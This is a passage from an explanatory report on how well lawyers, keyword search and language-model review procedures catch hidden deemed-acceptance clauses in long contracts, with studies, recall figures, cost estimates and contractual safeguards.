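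The lawyers also easily found a new clause on page 11 of a marked-up licence agreement. Harvey Assistant flagged it along with many false alarms, and Vincent AI couldn't identify which text was new. A customer checking a revised contract attached to a change notice would face much the same task.

### A comparison from 2026

*Contract Review Comparison*, published by the contract-review vendor Ivo, included Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model than those in the Onit study. Three lawyers scored reviews of 19 real contracts without knowing who had written each review. Reviews by a lawyer with eight years' experience received 4.56 out of 10, those by Ivo's product 4.52 and those by Claude for Word 3.50.

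Ivo's study is weak evidence about missed clauses. Ivo calls it independent but ran it itself, and one lawyer can't represent the profession. The judges had no fixed answer key, and the overall score combined issue spotting with formatting, comments and the neatness of edits. The lawyer spent about 32 minutes per contract, including editing, which may be normal for a non-disclosure agreement but would be far too little for a 120-page contract. Some newer studies don't test human readers. *A Few Good Clauses*, for example, tests six models on 24 contracts and uses human labels only as the answer key.

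### Different kinds of mistake

Ordinary users mostly miss the clause because they don't read the contract. Models process all the text they receive, but they either don't flag the clause or quote only part of it. Lawyers fall somewhere in between, because they read the contract but have limited time and decide what is worth mentioning.

Human readers also differ a lot from one another, so a customer who hires one lawyer doesn't know how much that lawyer will catch. Legal Futures' *AI beats average legal mind but not best-performing lawyers* describes a 2018 test by LawGeex, a vendor of contract-review software, in which 20 American lawyers checked five non-disclosure agreements. Academic lawyers had set the answers. The lawyers averaged 85% and LawGeex's software 94%, but one lawyer identified 55% of the issues in one agreement, while the best found 97% in another.

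Variety among human readers can be useful because one person may catch what another misses. In Arbel and Hoffman's hidden-clause experiment, lawyers predicted the right outcome nearly 60% of the time, well below the models' 88%. But about 26% of the people correctly answered both questions about the unsold bottles, including the one about price that all six models got wrong.

### Checking only what the model flagged

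Many companies will want a person to check the model's work. If that person reads only the flagged passages, the check can remove false alarms but can't add a missed clause:

recall after the check = model's recall × share of its correct alarms that the person accepts

In the earlier example of 1,000 contracts, 100 of them with a deemed-acceptance term, GPT-4.1 would flag about 93 real terms and 180 harmless passages. A perfect checker would discard the 180 and keep the 93. A checker who wrongly dismissed 5% of the real terms would keep about 88, which would lower recall.

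The other seven terms are in the roughly 727 contracts the model didn't flag. If someone read all of those with the junior lawyers' 84.5% recall, they would find about six of the seven. That is probably optimistic, because a clause the model misses may also be hard for a person to see. The reader would also have to stay alert through about 100 contracts without the term for each one that contained it.

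*From Process to Evidence* (2026) explains the problem by distinguishing errors of commission from errors of omission. If a model's summary gives the customer ten business days to object instead of five, a lawyer can look up the clause and correct the number. But if the summary leaves out the portal schedule, nothing in it shows the omission, so the lawyer has to repeat the review to find it.

Human readers may miss visible errors as well as omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and others in which physicians checked AI-drafted patient messages containing planted errors. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the factual errors and about the same share of the omissions. Medicine is a different setting, and a lawyer with the agreement open might do better. But patient messages are short, whereas a lawyer checking a two-page summary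 against the supply agreement would have to search 120 pages for a missing sentence.

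## Which review procedures catch more of these clauses, and what do they cost?

When a customer wants to find the portal sentence without reading 120 pages, the evidence favours asking a model one precise question about the whole agreement, provided it fits in the model's context window. A second pass by a different model catches some of the clauses the first one missed. No published study seems to have compared all the procedures on the same contracts, so the figures come from different tests and don't give a strict ranking.

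The costs below assume a price of $4 per million input tokens and leave out the model's answers, which are short.

### Searching for words

Word search needs no AI. A reviewer searches the agreement for "deemed", "unless" and "failure to object" and reads each sentence that comes up. The software finds every term on the list, so when a clause is missed, it is nearly always because the list didn't include its wording.

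In the example agreement, searching for "unless" finds the portal sentence, but the other two search terms don't. All three miss a change notice that "takes effect on the sixth Business Day save where the Customer has served a Dispute Notice" and the wording "A notice that the recipient has not disputed in writing within the Objection Period is agreed". A search for the exact phrase "failure to object" also misses "if the Customer fails to object". Adding "save where", "not disputed" and "fails to" would help, but a drafter can always use different wording.

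A longer list also means more reading. If "unless" occurs once in every 800 words, the agreement contains it 75 times, and spending 20 seconds on each takes 25 minutes.

Keyword search is still worth running because it can succeed where more advanced systems fail. *ACORD* (Wang, Zubkov and colleagues, 2025) tested how well search systems find contract clauses that match a lawyer's query. Several systems scored zero on "as-is clause", the usual term for a clause stating that something is sold without warranties. The researchers say a keyword search would have been nearly perfect. Results improved significantly when they replaced the short label with a fuller description, though they tried this with only two queries.

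### One question about the whole agreement

The simplest procedure with a language model is to give it the full contract and a single request. For the example agreement, the customer could write: "List every provision under which the Customer counts as accepting, approving or owing something because it did not respond in time. Quote each one in full, with the definition of its deadline and any rule on how to object." Someone can then use the quotations to check the answer against the contract.

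ContractEval, by Liu and colleagues, used this procedure. The proprietary models it tested wrongly reported 1.1% to 7.2% of the clauses as absent and often quoted clauses incompletely.

Putting many questions into one prompt costs less but may change the answers. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tests this by varying the other questions and the requested form of answer while keeping the contract and main question the same. It reports that these changes can correct some answers and introduce errors in others, leaving the average score almost unchanged. A customer worried about deemed acceptance needs the answer to that question to be right, whatever the average score, so it should have its own prompt.

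In *What Legal AI Benchmarks Reveal That Model Names Don’t*, a sponsored article, Lewis makes a bigger claim for separate checks. He describes a 2026 comparison between 11 AI models and the software sold by LegalOn, the company he runs. The models received the full contract and all the guidelines at once, while LegalOn's system checked each guideline separately against a specific part of the contract. Another language model judged 3,282 pairs of reviews without knowing which system had written each review.

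LegalOn came first on all 21 kinds of provision. It led the next-best model by 87 Elo points, which on the standard scale means winning about 62% of comparisons against that model, counting a tie as half a win. Lewis also reports that LegalOn took 2.3 seconds per contract and Claude Opus 4.6 took 40.4.

The comparison doesn't show that separate checks caused the lead, because LegalOn's system also contained its own legal content, and the raw models were never asked about one guideline at a time. Lewis doesn't give a recall figure, but he reports that the models often found the right topic and misjudged the standard, for example by accepting a right to review a manuscript when the review period was too short. A model could likewise quote the portal sentence without mentioning that five business days is very little time.

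### Splitting the text and asking about each part

A model with a small context window can't process 80,000 tokens at once, so software has to split the agreement and ask the same question about each piece. Splitting might also help a model with a large window, since long inputs can make models reason less well.

*ChunkRank* (Nautiyal, Bhatt and Nautiyal, 2026) found no such benefit. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 questions about documents, supplied either whole or in pieces, and counted the answers that exactly matched the reference answer.

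| Questions | In pieces | Whole document |
|---|---|---|
| One passage needed, first set (100) | 36.0% | 35.0% |
| One passage needed, second set (100) | 59.0% | 57.0% |
| Several passages needed (136) | 34.6% | 55.1% |

The small differences in the first two rows could easily be due to chance, and the pieces used only 2% more input tokens. The large difference in the last row comes from an artificial test in which the researchers cut documents averaging about 1,300 tokens into pieces of 256 tokens. They say this doesn't show that reading whole documents is better in general. Their software also had to pick one answer from all the pieces, whereas a contract reviewer can keep every passage the model flags.

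Even so, the problem that caused the loss would also affect a deemed-acceptance term split between pages 4, 60 and 105. No ordinary-sized piece of the contract contains all three parts, so the model never processes them together.

A cut can also fall in the middle of a clause. Klem and Al (2025), in *LLMs for LLMs*, address this by adding an extra piece across every cut, made from the second half of one piece and the first half of the next. For the example agreement, ten pieces of 8,000 tokens would need nine extra ones, bringing the total to 152,000 tokens and raising the cost from $0.32 to $0.61. On CUAD, their method made a small model, Qwen-2 7B, perform up to 9% better than an earlier method, but it also included new prompts and rules for choosing between answers, so the extra pieces may not account for all of the gain. They also can't bring together sentences that are a hundred pages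 apart.

Each piece the model reviews adds another chance of a false alarm. If a model has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless piece, independently of the others, an agreement with 19 harmless pieces has a 62% chance of at least one false alarm. In the table's first set of 100 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 returned answers from two or more pieces for 70 questions.

### Retrieving the likely passages first

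Software can also rank the pieces by how well they match the question and give the model only the best matches. This is much cheaper, but the model will miss any clause that the ranking leaves out.

Han and Jalagam (2025), in *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models*, tested such rankings on CUAD for the software company Box. They trained a ranking model on features such as shared words, the position of each piece, and the names and dates in it. Compared with the ordinary ranking, the learned one raised the F1 score from 0.75 to 0.80 with 8,192 tokens of selected text, and from 0.66 to 0.76 with 4,096. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.80 with 8,192 tokens chosen by another of their methods and 0.77 with a limit of 64,000 tokens, so well-chosen extracts did at least as well as far more text.

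The researchers also ranked the passages using the correct answers, which a real customer would not have. F1 then reached 0.94 with only 4,096 tokens, compared with 0.76 for the same model using the learned ranking. Choosing the wrong passages therefore accounted for about three-quarters of the model's shortfall from a perfect score.

These results cover only a few of CUAD's 41 categories, mainly names and dates. They include the notice period for stopping a renewal, which is the category closest to deemed acceptance, but it has no separate score. The researchers trained the ranking model on 10% of the documents and tested it on 5%, or about 26 contracts, so a gain of 0.05 may be partly luck.

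A stronger model can improve the ranking further. In the ACORD tests by Wang and colleagues, relevant clauses filled about 51% of the top five places in a keyword ranking and 81% after GPT-4o re-sorted the first 100 results, adjusted for queries with few good matches. But people had already extracted the clauses from their contracts, and the researchers expect worse results when software has to extract them. ACORD also scores systems on finding several good examples to copy when drafting, while a reviewer may need to find a single dangerous sentence.

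Retrieval is less reliable when a passage makes sense only alongside another one. In *CRAwLeR*, Jalocha and Michelsen (2026) wrote questions about Danish and Polish statutes in which the right passage depends on a cross-reference. A language model first added a short explanation of the context to every passage. Even then, the best system put the right passage in its top ten results for only 55% of the Danish questions and 59% of the Polish ones. Keyword ranking did so for 39% and 47%. The questions were deliberately hard, because the researchers had removed those that a system could answer without the context. About a fifth of the questions they checked by hand were defective.

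One failure resembles the problem with clause 14 of the example agreement, which requires signatures "except as the Schedules provide". A Danish passage about waiting lists for elderly people's homes contained a general rule and, in another section, an exception. The added explanation described the rule correctly but omitted the exception, which the question was about.

If retrieval picks out the portal sentence 59% of the time and the model then finds it 93% of the time, the overall chance of catching it is only about 55%. Retrieval doesn't always miss this much. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026) reports retrieval recall between 94% and 98% in a legal competition task.

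Explaining every passage is expensive because the model must read the whole document each time. With 160 passages of 500 tokens, it would read the example agreement 160 times, which would cost $51.20 before any discount for repeated text. *Rethinking Document Indexing for LLM-based Analysis* (2026) counts one-time costs like this separately from the cost of each question. A company that will question the same contracts for years can spread the one-time cost over many questions, but a customer with one question about one agreement would do better to have the model read the whole agreement.

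### Comparing the agreement with standard terms

A customer that has its own standard terms or an earlier version of the agreement can compare the supplier's draft against that text. Ordinary comparison software marks every inserted word, so it would show the portal sentence however the supplier had phrased it. This works well when the supplier has edited the customer's template, but if the supplier sends its own form, the software marks nearly everything. The software also won't mark a deemed-acceptance term that was already in the customer's template, because that text hasn't changed.

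Someone still has to decide which changes matter. In *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025), Topollai, Dimlioglu and colleagues tested software for this with Con Edison, a New York utility. They used 430 real revisions of standard provisions, of which 287 counted as acceptable. A Llama model without special training classified 65.7% correctly, slightly worse than the 66.7% it would have got by accepting every revision. A classifier trained on about 27,000 artificial revisions got 84.7%.

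Most of the labels were rough because the researchers generally treated a revision as unacceptable if the negotiators had edited it. The test therefore measures what Con Edison's negotiators changed, not what was legally dangerous. The classifier also learned from revisions of existing provisions, so it may have no standard provision to compare with a new sentence among portal instructions.

### Running the review more than once

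A second pass seems to offer a large gain for little money. If a model misses 7% of clauses, and a second pass misses 7% independently, both miss only 0.07 × 0.07, or about 0.5%. In general:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, if the first missed)

If the first pass misses 7% of these clauses and the second pass misses half of those, the combined miss rate is 3.5%. If the second pass misses all of them, the rate stays at 7%.

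Language models tend to miss the same errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two different models were each tested on the same 150 known errors. One found 56 and the other found 64, with 35 in common. Together they found 85, or 56.7%, whereas independent reviews with the same individual scores would have found about 64%. The second model found 43% of all the errors but only 31% of those the first had missed. Two reviews by the same model found only 42.7% between them, so using a different model still helped. These were general error checks, which missed far more than contract searches for a named clause do, so the percentages don't carry over directly.

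Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even across companies. These results don't show how often two models fail on the same question, so they are only indirect evidence about missed clauses.

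Combining the passes by majority vote discards any clause that only one model flags. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. In the competition task mentioned earlier, a vote among nine models answered 71 of 82 questions correctly and a single model answered 75, although voting did better on another task.

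Running the same model several times and choosing one of its answers rarely helps with long texts. In *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems*, Byerly and Khashabi (2024) ran each of eight models eight times per question, then chose an answer by vote or had GPT-4o pick the best one. Only 3 of 56 combinations of model and task improved significantly. The models date from 2024, and the texts averaged about 3,600 to 18,400 words, well below the 60,000 words in the example.

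A contract reviewer can check every passage that any pass flags, instead of having the passes vote. Recall is then at least as high as that of the best single pass, but false alarms add up. If each pass wrongly flags 20% of harmless contracts, two independent passes together flag 36% of them.

The second pass can also use the first pass's answers. When Han and Jalagam had a model check and correct extracted values, agreement with CUAD's answers rose from 73.3% to 80.5%. Retrying when values were missing raised F1 by only 0.01 to 0.02.

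### What the procedures cost

At $4 per million tokens, asking one question about 80,000 tokens of contract text costs $0.32. Asking all 41 CUAD questions separately costs $13.12. Providers may charge less for text that a customer sends repeatedly (caching). If the repeated text cost a tenth of the normal price, the 41 questions would cost about $1.60.

| Procedure | Input cost, one question | Typical failure |
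|---|---|---|
| Word search | None | Wording that isn't on the list |
| One question, whole agreement | $0.32 | An incomplete quotation, or a missed clause |
| Ten pieces with nine overlaps | $0.61 | A term divided between distant pages |
| Retrieval of 8,192 tokens | $0.03, plus the index | A clause that the ranking leaves out |
| Model compares agreement and template | $0.64, if both are equally long | A change that looks acceptable |
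| Two passes over the whole agreement | $0.64 | A clause that both passes miss |

Human review costs far more than querying the model. Han and Jalagam put the typical rate at large American law firms at $500 to $900 an hour. At $500 an hour, spending three minutes checking one passage costs $25, the same as asking the model 78 questions.

Asking one question about each of 1,000 agreements as long as the example would cost $320. If 100 of them contained a deemed-acceptance term, checking GPT-4.1's 93 correct alarms and 180 false ones would cost about $6,800. A second pass would add $320, plus about $3,600 to check 144 more harmless passages if its false alarms were independent of the first pass's. If it found half of the seven terms the first pass missed, each additional term found would cost roughly $1,100. That is good value if a missed term can double a price, but not if it can only move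 a delivery slot.

### Protection that doesn't depend on finding the clause

Before signing, the customer can ask for a clause that overrides any deemed-acceptance term, even one nobody has found. It might read: "Despite anything else in this Agreement, the Customer accepts a change, invoice or delivery only by a signed document. Its silence is not acceptance." Without the opening words, the supplier could argue that a specific sentence in a schedule prevails over this general clause.

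A supplier with a standard form may refuse this protection. The schedule may also begin with "despite anything else", which leaves two clauses each written to override the other. The protection does not reliably cover conduct beyond silence. If a customer pays a raised price for six months, a court may treat the payments as agreement. A contract may also be unable to remove a statutory deadline, such as the one for a pay less notice under British construction legislation.

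After signing, the customer can send a standing objection, a letter objecting to every future change notice that the customer doesn't accept in writing. But the supplier can fairly reply that the schedule requires an objection "within five Business Days" of posting, and that the customer sent the letter months before the notice existed. The customer also can't change the agreement on its own by announcing a different rule.

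A safer version automatically objects to each notice as soon as it appears, and a person withdraws the objection if the change is welcome. If nobody acts, the customer has objected instead of accepted. This needs software that checks the portal reliably, recognises change notices and sends the objection in the permitted form. The method fails if the portal login expires or the supplier posts the change under another title. Objecting can also hurt the customer if the agreement lets the supplier respond by suspending deliveries or terminating.

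A calendar entry takes the least work, but someone has to find the response window first. A single entry works well for a renewal, but change notices need a recurring one. If the window is five days and a decision takes two, someone must check the portal at least every three business days, even when the usual person is on holiday. Each notice then needs its own deadline. If the agreement doesn't make clear whether the day of posting counts, the customer should enter the earlier date.
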